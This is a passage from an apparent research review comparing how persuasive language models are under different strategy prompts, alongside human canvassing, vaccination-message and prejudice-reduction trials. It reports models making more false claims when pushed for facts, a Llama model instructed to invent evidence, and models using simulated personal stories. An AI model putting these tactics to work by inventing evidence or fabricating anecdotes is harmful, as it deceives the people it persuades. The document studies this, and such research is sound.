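How well a technique transfers may depend on the kind of evidence used to prove it. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared messages backed by different kinds of evidence. They worked with UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare system, and randomly assigned patients due a Covid booster to receive one of 14 text messages or none. They then checked vaccination records for 314,824 patients. Among those sent no message, 12.4 per cent got the booster within four weeks.

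Some of the messages drew on earlier field experiments. Text reminders had already raised first vaccinations among the same system's patients, and this time they raised booster uptake by 1.1 points on average. The wording "claim your dose", meant to make patients feel that the vaccine already belonged to them, had also done well before. Messages with this wording raised uptake by 0.8 points more than other reminders with booking links, but that comparison was exploratory, and a narrower, preregistered one showed no clear advantage.

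Other messages had support only from an online experiment that ran at the same time. Among its 1,774 participants, correcting misconceptions about the booster or congratulating people on their earlier doses raised their stated intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among real patients, neither message worked detectably better than a plain reminder.

Expert opinion was the worst predictor of which message would work. When the researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences which of three messages would do best, 60 per cent picked the one that encouraged patients to save time by getting the booster and a flu shot together. It was the only one of the 14 messages that did not significantly beat sending no message.

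The effect of being reminded at all transferred reliably in this case. The advantage of one wording over another was much less reliable, and it held up best where the wording had already changed what people did. These results come from one healthcare system and a few messages, so the ranking of the kinds of evidence is tentative. But they are a reason to trust deep canvassing, which is supported by field experiments, more than techniques supported only by survey answers.

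### Whether the type of message predicts success

Hewitt and colleagues looked for types of message that work better everywhere. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features that academics or campaign consultants believe matter, including whether it was negative, stated new facts, appealed to anger or enthusiasm, or used ordinary people as speakers. The researchers then checked which features went with larger effects in each election.

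A feature could have shown a consistent, significant result across elections in 39 cases, but only one did. In that case, "pushy" advertisements, which tell viewers bluntly what to think, made people like the candidate more in both 2020 contests, though not more likely to vote for the candidate. Consultants had worried that pushiness might put voters off.

Within a single election, the main advertisement features together explained up to 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. But this is of little use for prediction if the features that help in one election make no difference in the next. The features were also not randomly assigned, so a negative advertisement may have differed from a positive one in many other ways.

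Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, got round this by writing the messages themselves. They took 14 types of argument, such as appeals to expertise, moral claims and attacks on opponents' motives, and used each type to argue for and against 12 British policies. This gave 14 × 12 × 2 = 336 arguments. In the main experiment, 3,317 people saw pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one. The statistical model works like a league table, in which an argument gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one. It splits each argument's strength into three parts:

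strength = baseline for that side of the issue + average for the type + what is peculiar to this argument

Appeals to expertise were the strongest type of argument on average, while metaphors and personal attacks were the weakest. But arguments of the same type varied much more from issue to issue than the type averages varied from each other. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for a sugar tax and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Even the top ranking is uncertain, since Blumenau and Lauderdale put the probability that appeals to expertise are really the strongest type at 0.53.

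People can pick an argument as persuasive without being persuaded by it, so the two researchers ran a second experiment with 6,600 new people. Some saw the strongest arguments for a policy and the weakest against it, and others saw the reverse. Support for a sugar tax differed by 19 points between the two groups, and the first experiment predicted fairly well which policies would show the largest differences. So some arguments are much more persuasive than others, though knowing an argument's type does little to predict how persuasive it will be.

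Some of the variation followed a pattern. When a type of argument worked well for one side of an issue, it tended to work well for the other side too, which suggests that some types suit some issues. Different groups of people mostly agreed about which arguments were strong. Both findings suggest that the topic is more important to check than the audience before using a technique somewhere new. Personal stories would have been a useful test, but Blumenau and Lauderdale left them out because they could not write one for every issue. Canvassers who want to use stories on a new topic may have the same difficulty.

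All of these differences come from surveys. In real campaigns, the effects may be too small to vary much. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, both in those nine and in the 40 earlier experiments. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in their surveys are about a hundred times as large as those of the same kind of advertising in a real campaign.

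Druckman, reviewing the literature on persuasion, describes it as "fragmented, with few generalizable findings". That is fair for techniques meant to change what people think, but a little too harsh for reminders to vote or get vaccinated, which have worked many times.

### Judging a smaller effect with a model

Suppose a model uses the invented technique from the example above in a new experiment, and the result is d = 0.03. This is less than half the human average of 0.08, but it is well inside the range of −0.04 to 0.20 that people would produce in new settings, even before allowing for sampling error. If the human average came from small published studies, it was probably too high as well. So neither this result nor one of d = 0.15 would give a reason to think that the technique works differently for the model than for people.

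This defence works less well when a technique loses to another instruction inside the same experiment, as deep canvassing did in the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues. Models using deep canvassing and models using the basic prompt were tested with the same kind of participants, topics and questionnaire, so a factor that shrank all effects equally could not explain why deep canvassing did worse. The setting could still favour one technique over another, as it did with the vaccination messages, so the result is more direct evidence about deep canvassing in that setting than about models.

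Testing people and models side by side would separate the effect of the setting from that of the model, but only with more than one version of the technique. A strategy prompt is one wording of a technique, just as a single argument about a sugar tax is one way of making a comparison with another country. Blumenau and Lauderdale needed 24 arguments of each type to tell a weak type from a weak example. An experiment with only one deep canvassing prompt can't show whether a weak result comes from the technique or from that prompt.

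## Experiments that assign persuasion strategies to models

Most of what is known about how influence techniques rank when a model uses them comes from the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues in which deep canvassing was less persuasive than the basic prompt. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 19 models and 707 political positions. The studies had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

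### The eight prompts

The participants were adults who answered online surveys for pay. Each rated a policy on three 0–100 scales, one of which asked whether it would have good consequences, and wrote down their reasons. Most then exchanged messages with a model that argued for the policy, while the control group mostly chatted with a model about subjects such as dogs or iPhones. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could run to ten. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, everyone answered the same three questions again.

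The models differed between studies. In the first study, participants had one conversation with one of 13 models, some very small, and a second with GPT-4o. The second study relied mainly on Meta's Llama models. The third used GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o, all among the strongest models of the time.

For each conversation, the researchers drew one of eight prompts at random. One was the basic prompt. In the other seven, they cast the model as a canvasser with a speciality:

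- Information: lead with the most compelling evidence, concentrate on facts the person is unlikely to know, correct misconceptions, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.
- Deep canvassing: listen before arguing, and validate feelings while gently challenging inconsistencies.
- Storytelling: open with an emotional story about someone the model has supposedly spoken to online, ask for the person's own experiences, and work facts into the narrative.
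- Moral reframing: find out which values the person holds, such as fairness or loyalty, and show that the policy serves them.
- Norms: show that people like the listener, and authorities the listener respects, increasingly support the policy.
- Debate: combine many kinds of argument, including types that Blumenau and Lauderdale tested, and rebut every objection.
- Mega: choose freely among the six strategies above and switch between them.

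### Which prompts persuaded most

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.60 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing did 1.53 points worse than the basic prompt and moral reframing 0.78 points worse, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Subtracting these differences from 8.34 gives effects of about 6.8 points for deep canvassing and 7.6 for moral reframing, so both techniques changed opinions when a model used them, but less than ordinary arguing did.

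As a rough comparison, a single 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6 to 7 points, about as much as a whole conversation in the style of deep canvassing.

The table shows each prompt's effect relative to the basic prompt, in percentage points. Its last two columns cover only the third study, which had the strongest models.

| Prompt | Difference from basic, all studies | Difference from basic, third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
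|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The averages combine results that varied considerably. Deep canvassing trailed the basic prompt by 1.5 points in the first conversation of the first study and 0.7 in the second conversation, by 0.7 in the second study, and by 3.5 in the third. Both 0.7-point differences could be due to chance. Moral reframing was significantly worse than the basic prompt only in the third study.

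The deficit was largest in the study that had no weak models, which counts against the explanation that weak models lowered the technique's results by listening poorly. Stronger models may gain more from choosing their own approach, because they already argue well and an instruction to hold back weakens their arguments more, but the researchers did not test this.

Models given the mega prompt, which described every strategy, including the best one, did worse in all four sets of conversations than models given the information prompt alone. Evidently these models did not reliably recognise which strategy would work, or could not stick to it when they had the choice.

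### Claim density as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to claim density, which they call information density: prompts that produce more facts persuade more.

The researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, which came to 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average count correlated at 0.87 with the model's. Across prompts, the average number of claims correlated at 0.77 with the average opinion afterwards, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion.

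The slope makes it easy to work out what extra facts should be worth. If a model makes 15 more claims in a conversation, the predicted gain is

15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 0.23 to 0.38, so the gain could be about 3.5 to 5.7 points. The correlation is much less certain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, mainly because there were only eight prompts to compare.

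As this account predicts, the information prompt beat deep canvassing by the most in the set of conversations where the two differed most in number of claims. The next table compares the two in each set. The information prompt's predicted lead is the difference in number of claims multiplied by 0.30.

| Conversations | Extra claims under the information prompt | Predicted lead (pp) | Actual lead (pp) |
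|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first conversation | 7.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| First study, second conversation | 7.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Second study | 6.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Third study | 19.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fit is good, though partly by construction, since the researchers estimated the slope from these same averages.

Claim density is a much worse explanation for why deep canvassing did worse than the *basic* prompt. In the third study, models made about two fewer claims with deep canvassing than with the basic prompt, which should have put them 0.6 points behind, but they finished 3.5 behind. Norms are an even clearer exception. Models using them made nearly eight more claims than with the basic prompt, which should have put them 2.3 points ahead, but they finished 0.9 behind. All seven strategy prompts in that study did worse against the basic prompt than their claim counts would predict, so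 the basic prompt must have had some advantage besides the number of claims.

The order of the conversation may partly explain the deep canvassing result. The model was supposed to understand the participant before making its case, but participants could leave after two turns. Someone who left early might have answered a few friendly questions and never heard an argument.

More generally, the slope should not be treated as cause and effect because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. The differences in persuasion between prompts are causal, but the information prompt also asked for new facts, named studies, clear explanations and corrections of misconceptions, any of which could have persuaded people regardless of the number of claims. An experiment could test whether the number itself matters by varying only how many claims the messages contain and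 keeping their style and length the same.

To check that the result did not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims, the researchers repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and found an even stronger correlation of 0.90. This makes it unlikely that a counting error explains the result. It is weaker evidence about cause, because people who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot for that reason.

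In another part of the study, the researchers used a scoring model to select the most persuasive of several draft replies. With this selection, open-source models made 1.15 more claims per conversation and became 2.32 points more persuasive, but the slope accounts for only about 0.35 of those points. Claim density therefore helps explain why the information prompt beats deep canvassing, but it is far from a complete account of what makes a model persuasive.

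### The cost in accuracy

Models that made more factual claims also made more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored every claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81 per cent were accurate. The table compares the information prompt with the other seven prompts in the third study. Each cell gives the figure for the other seven first.

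| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Effect against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this means roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of two. Grok-3 made the most claims, more than half of them inaccurate, but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Models differ in how persuasive they are per claim.

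The second study found no evidence that false claims made the models more persuasive. The researchers told one large Llama model to invent evidence whenever a falsehood would be more persuasive than the truth. Its claims became less accurate, and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Across all the experimental conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

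The invention test was weak because accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the results fit the idea that inaccuracy is a by-product. A model that has to keep producing facts new to the reader may run out of true ones. If so, a more knowledgeable model could in principle keep the persuasive gain without the errors. However, the strongest models in this study lost more accuracy under the information prompt than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did.

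### Tailoring, debating and interviewing

A smaller pair of experiments had already cast doubt on elaborate strategies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the role of teachers' own political views in the classroom. They randomly assigned participants to a control condition or to one of four treatments:

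- one generic message with strong arguments
- one message tailored to the participant's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model asked questions meant to help participants find their own reasons for changing their minds

Two theories of persuasion predicted that the generic message would do worst. In one, arguments work better when they suit the listener. In the other, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument, which a conversation should encourage. Argyle and colleagues expected the motivational interview to do best because people who find their own reasons have nobody to argue against.

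None of the elaborate treatments clearly beat the generic message. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. It had no detectable effect on attitudes toward immigration. The researchers estimate that they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments, so any advantage they missed was probably small.

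Of the four strategies, the interview is the closest to the listening in deep canvassing. The model offered no arguments or new information and worked with what participants brought up. Its messages were so neutral that they looked much alike whether it was trying to move someone to the left or to the right. The weak result agrees with Santoro and colleagues' finding that good listening by human canvassers did not make people any more persuaded. It also fits the claim density explanation, since an interviewer who supplies no facts has a density close to zero.

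Listening may still have effects that a question about policy does not measure. On the education topic, both kinds of conversation made participants more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages did not. Participants showed no such gain on immigration. Argyle and colleagues think the topic may explain the difference, because in many of the education conversations the model was arguing for tolerance anyway.

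The two teams seem to disagree about whether a conversation persuades better than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. Small effects may explain the difference, because a 41 per cent advantage over a message with a 3-point effect is only 1.2 points, less than Argyle and colleagues' smaller study could reliably detect. Argyle and colleagues also tested only people who disagreed with the model's position, on two divisive subjects, and they warn that longer, repeated or face-to-face conversations might have different results.

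### Forbidding facts

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues studied 12 models across three elections. In one comparison, they forbade models to use facts and evidence, and those models persuaded less.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the slope across prompts, because the researchers changed the use of facts directly. But Chen and colleagues object that the ban may have made the models worse in general. A model that must avoid every factual statement about a candidate could easily become vague or evasive, and participants might be reacting to that. The experiment also compares some facts with none, so it supports the idea that facts help, but it can't show that twenty facts are better than ten, which the slope implies.

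### How far the ranking applies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested one wording each for deep canvassing and moral reframing in their comparison, and another wording might have closed a gap of one or two points. For comparison, two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in the same study. How closely the models' conversations resembled what human canvassers do is a separate question.

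The topics may have put deep canvassing at a particular disadvantage, because it seems to work mainly through a story about a member of the group at issue. The 707 positions included immigration and civil rights, but also corporation tax, flood defences, road maintenance and water infrastructure. For a topic like corporation tax, it is unclear whose story a model should tell. The researchers also did not measure prejudice.

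They also measured each prompt's effect only right after the conversation. The one-month follow-up covered GPT-4o's conversations as a whole, not each prompt separately. The ranking could look different a month later if changes of opinion produced by a burst of statistics fade faster than those produced by talking an issue through, but the study provides no evidence on whether they do.

Using paid participants may also favour the information prompt. On average they stayed well beyond the two turns required for their fee, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations of their own accord. They argue that the ranking of strategies should hold up better than the size of the effects, because experiments on paid online samples usually agree with experiments on representative ones. That argument is reasonable for other surveys but less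 convincing for a chatbot, because people can close it when the figures bore them.

### Later models

The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Chen and colleagues came closest to updating the comparison. They gave the same information prompt to newer models in two experiments in August and November 2025, but did not test deep canvassing or moral reframing.

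The information prompt had no overall advantage in either experiment. The November results below are the percentages of people whose position on a policy moved toward the side the model argued for, relative to a placebo group, averaged over two issues and both sides of each.

| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
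| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The prompt that did best in the earlier comparison cut the effect almost in half with GPT-5. In the August experiment, the effect with GPT-4.1 fell similarly, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. This is surprising because earlier models from the same company had gained a great deal from the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten features. Conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model urged people to do something, such as call a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given only the plain instruction. These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since a model may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems to be changing their mind. Still, if the number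 of facts were the main driver of persuasion in these conversations, it should have correlated with opinion change.

Strong models may now choose good arguments without help, so telling them to rely on facts can keep them from using something better. But the two studies also differ in country, outcome measure and number of issues, and two American issues are a narrow basis for overturning a result from 707 British ones. Still, if the information prompt's advantage depends on the model, the weaker performance of deep canvassing may too.

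No published experiment appears to have repeated the full comparison of attitudes with current models. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the eight strategies it compares are different and are aimed at getting people to act. Nobody yet knows whether a current model would still persuade less with the 2025 deep canvassing prompt than with no strategy.

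## Trials that rebuild human interventions with a model

Comparing prompts shows which instruction persuades most, but not whether a model can do the job of a particular human intervention. Several teams have tested this by taking an intervention that had worked with people, instructing a model to carry it out, and measuring the outcomes the human version was meant to change. Most of these trials look more encouraging than the eight-prompt comparison, including for deep canvassing.

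### Deep canvassing on immigration

*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to the doorstep experiments on immigration. Among 1,108 American adults, the model-led conversation reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and raised support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14) relative to a placebo chat about smartphones. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale.

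It is unclear how much of the initial effect lasted. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, 2.56 points would be d ≈ 0.10, or most of the initial effect. But an earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, put the surviving share at 30 to 40 per cent. Both figures could describe the same measure only if the standard deviation were about 49 points, close to the maximum of 50 on a 0–100 scale, so the analysis probably changed between versions. The later summary mentions a lasting change only in prejudice, so the evidence for a lasting change in policy views is weaker.

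Costello and colleagues also analysed the transcripts, with a model's help, to see which exchanges accompanied the largest changes in attitude. The best predictor, for both prejudice and policy views, was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change.

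This agrees with the field experiments in which hearing a story about a member of the group was enough, and voters did not need a story of their own. It is harder to reconcile with the claim density explanation, in which facts account for most of the persuasion. The two findings may be compatible, because claim density explains differences between prompts, while the transcript analysis compares conversations that all used the same instructions. If a canvassing prompt keeps facts to a minimum, any conversation may contain too few to make a visible difference.

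The transcript analysis also shows only a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned participants to hear a story, and a person who readily admits to knowing no immigrants may already be more open to changing their mind. Santoro and colleagues' experiment with human canvassers is better evidence that the story itself matters, because they randomly assigned the story.

### Moral reframing on transgender rights

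Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined deep canvassing with moral reframing. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. Everyone had already filled in a questionnaire on how much they cared about five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers gave the model each person's answers and instructed it to argue in terms of the values that mattered most to that person.

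The instructions also set out the stages of a canvassing conversation, to be completed in about six exchanges. The model was to make contact, draw out and endorse the person's values, build understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories, make the moral case, and suggest something the person could do. In one conversation, a participant began by saying that they did not recognise people who see themselves as trans. By the end, the participant thought that policies on bathroom access should be approved "so that we can all live peacefully".

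The immediate gains ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the outcome and the statistical method. The table gives the estimates from the method that corrects most thoroughly for differences between the groups. Warmth is in points on a 0–100 thermometer, and the other rows are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people | 3.9 | 1.7 |
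| Agreement with statements on rights | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Index combining all three | 0.22 | 0.10 |

None of the effects measured after one week is statistically significant, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects had largely faded. This fits the results for warmth and willingness to act, but the effect on agreement with the statements on rights did not shrink. It lost significance because more than half of the participants did not return for the second survey, which made the estimate much less precise. The trial therefore does not show whether the change in opinions about rights lasted the week.

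Comparing the chatbot with no conversation also limits what the trial can show. Crabtree and colleagues chose this comparison because a campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot wants to know how much it achieves over doing nothing. But the effect includes everything that comes with six exchanges, such as thinking about the subject for several minutes or guessing what answer the researchers want. A placebo chat, like the one about smartphones, controls for some of these influences.

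No participants had a conversation without the moral reframing, so its contribution is unknown. Participants whose conversation matched their two most important values warmed 4.8 points more than those whose conversation matched neither, but this is a correlation, and no such difference appeared a week later. The model also tended to argue from fairness, whatever the person's own priorities.

### What unequal dropout does to a result

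In the same trial, 12.2 per cent of the people assigned to the conversation left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. This difference in dropout could by itself make the conversation group look friendlier to transgender people.

Crabtree and colleagues tested how bad this could be with a method called Lee bounds. Its logic is that the control group must still contain people who would have quit if they had been given the conversation. About 98.5 per cent of the control group finished and 87.8 per cent of the conversation group, so these hidden quitters make up

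(98.5 − 87.8) ÷ 98.5 ≈ 11 per cent

of the control group's answers. In the worst case for the model, they are the 11 per cent with the least favourable answers. Removing those answers makes the two groups comparable again and gives the lowest effect consistent with the data. Removing the most favourable 11 per cent gives the highest.

Under the worst-case assumption about dropout, the effects were −2.0 points for warmth, −0.14 standard deviations for agreement with the statements on rights and −0.05 for the combined index. Only willingness to act stayed above zero, at 0.07. In that case, the conversations might not have improved people's feelings or opinions.

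The true effects are probably better than this worst case, which requires every extra quitter to come from the very bottom of the scale. Correcting for warmth measured before the conversation lowered the estimated gain in warmth from 5.2 points to about 4, as one would expect if less friendly people quit somewhat more often, but the remaining gain is probably real.

Dropout is a more serious problem in the study by Offer-Westort and colleagues, who rebuilt the South Florida canvass as an automated social media conversation about prejudice against transgender people. Their estimates were positive and significant after statistical adjustment, but the bounds that allow for unequal dropout include zero.

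Their agent uses language-processing software to detect what topic a person has raised, then sends a relevant prewritten message instead of generating one. People wrote these messages based on the original canvassers' scripts. Some give information and others describe other people's experiences. This makes the trial an unusual test of whether the canvassers' words work without a canvasser. Unlike a language model, the agent cannot stray from the script, but it also cannot answer a remark that nobody anticipated. If the trial found no effect, it would be hard to tell whether that was because the agent isn't human or because it can't hold a proper conversation.

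The canvassing experiments handle dropout better because even voters who refuse to talk get the follow-up survey. Online, people who quit the chat usually quit the questionnaire too. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by running the survey separately at a later date and paying people to answer it whether or not they finished the chat.

### Imagining life as a refugee

The only one of these trials to set a narrative technique against a factual conversation produced a clear win for the narrative, at least in Britain. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, used gpt-oss 20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI that anyone can download. They tested four conversations:

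- Roleplay: participants imagined themselves as a refugee in a series of scenes, such as leaving home or reaching a border, and described what they thought and felt.
- Empathy: the model asked them to consider the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees experience.
- Interview: the model asked about their values and reasons, without offering facts or counterarguments.
- Debunking: participants named their concerns, and the model corrected misconceptions with evidence such as United Nations statistics.

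A control group chatted with the model about an everyday subject. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each conversation raised support than the control chat did. "Helping" covers how willing people were to support refugees and how responsible they felt for them.

| Conversation | Helping, UK | Policies, UK | Helping, Kenya | Policies, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
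| Empathy | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Debunking | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

In the British experiment, with 554 people, roleplay beat debunking by 8.7 points on helping and 4.5 on support for policies. Bashardoust and colleagues argue that facts do little because attitudes to refugees depend on perceived threat and group identity. The Kenyan results don't fit this explanation well, because debunking worked there and raised support for policies about as much as roleplay did. The Kenyan sample had only 250 people, so the differences between conversations are uncertain, but there is no sign that facts are useless in general.

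Debunking was also a weaker alternative to roleplay than the information prompt in the eight-prompt comparison. It answered the concerns that participants raised, whereas the information prompt told models to stress evidence that people were unlikely to know. In Britain, roleplay's lead on helping was 9.7 points over the control chat but 7.5 points over a written flyer of facts. This implies that the flyer had an effect of about 2 points, roughly twice that of the debunking conversation. Since the debunking model did no better than a flyer, it was probably not making the best use of facts.

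Roleplay also had the advantage of running for twelve rounds, while the other three conversations ran for six. Its effect on helping remained after correcting for how long people spent, but conversations of equal length would have been more convincing than a correction made afterwards.

A third experiment, again with 554 people in Britain, followed up after two weeks. The estimated effects of roleplay were then 5.9 points on helping and 9.6 on policies, close to the immediate estimates, but neither was statistically significant. The experiment did not measure opinions beforehand, which made any effect harder to detect. The results are compatible with either a lasting change or none.

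### Talking with a simulated opponent

Contact between groups is another well-tested way to reduce hostility, but people tend to avoid it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) replaced the member of the other group with a model instructed to answer as a typical supporter of the opposing party. They ran five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans.

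Replacing the human opponent with a model made people more willing to talk. Participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent who disagreed with them and a period spent contemplating their own death. They would accept 9.7 minutes of contemplation to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a model.

In one experiment, Democrats talked for ten minutes with a simulated Republican about environmental policy, argued with a model about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders. Those who talked with the simulated Republican then rated real Republicans at 29 on the 0–100 thermometer, compared with 17 in both other groups (d = 0.58). The cats-and-dogs chat had no more effect than the video game, so chatting with a friendly machine cannot by itself explain the difference. The analysis included 198 people from the political conversation and 244 and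 237 from the other groups, so unequal dropout or exclusions may have inflated the difference somewhat.

In a larger experiment, five-minute conversations produced an immediate gain of 9.8 points, of which about 1 point remained after a week. Another study found some effect on behaviour. After talking with the simulated opponent, 67 per cent of people chose to have a real conversation with someone from the other party, compared with 61 per cent of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

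The model may achieve this differently from people. According to a large meta-analysis that Lira Luttges and colleagues cite, human contact works mostly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge. Santoro and Broockman also found that opponents grew friendlier when they described their perfect day to each other, but not when they debated their disagreements. Talking about political disagreements with a model did help. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can listen to the other side's views more calmly when nobody is there to judge them.

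The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The simulated opponents contradicted stereotypes far more than the cats-and-dogs chatbots did, while differing less in warmth, but a conversation about pets was unlikely to contradict a stereotype about Republicans. A more useful finding is that people whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also warmed to it more. The simulated Republicans were less favourable to green consumption than real ones, but Democrats had expected even less support, so the flawed imitation still made their beliefs more accurate.

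### Shared identity and deliberation

Two trials reproduced only some of the intended effects of the human intervention. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) started from the theory that people help outsiders more once they see them as members of a larger shared group. Earlier experiments had mostly given people a text to read. In this trial, GPT-4o spent five rounds trying to persuade non-Latino White Americans that immigrants from Latin America shared an American identity with them, that the immigrants could be both Latin American and American, or that the two groups were separate. A control group discussed technology.

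Both inclusive conversations made the 658 people in the analysis less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group (d = −0.32 for shared identity and −0.29 for dual identity). According to the theory, this should have made them more helpful, but the conversations had no overall effect on willingness to give or to act, or on how many people signed up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. Willingness to act was higher after the shared-identity conversation than in the control group (d = 0.24), but with several outcomes and conversations to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance.

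Even the change in how people saw the immigrants is less secure than it looks. Jeboda and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly say what the model had talked about. This removed about 35 per cent of the shared-identity group, even under a relaxed rule, but 2 per cent of the control group. The model had kept to its assigned message, so the problem was what people took from it. Excluding them has the same effect as unequal dropout, because only those who took in the message remain in the shared-identity group, while nearly everyone remains in the control group.

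In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss policies in small groups and question experts who disagree. Participants' opinions often change, and on some issues political opponents move closer together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a model changes opinions in the same way. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policies with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chatted about travel. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

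Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, and the travel chats showed no such pattern. But the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. On a 0–10 scale, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but rose by a negligible 0.03 in the conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and grew slightly in the conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group.

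Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users too readily, which human opponents would not do. A simpler possibility is that the poll reduces polarisation by bringing people together with fellow citizens from the other side, whereas the model conversation provided only information and someone to discuss it with. Researchers could test this by giving the model an opposing view to defend, like the simulated opponents in the contact experiments.

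### Why these trials look more favourable

The results for deep canvassing differ mainly because only the eight-prompt comparison included a basic prompt. Deep canvassing beat the control group in both trials, but the basic prompt did better still. If Costello and colleagues had tested a basic prompt, it might have beaten deep canvassing in their trial too.

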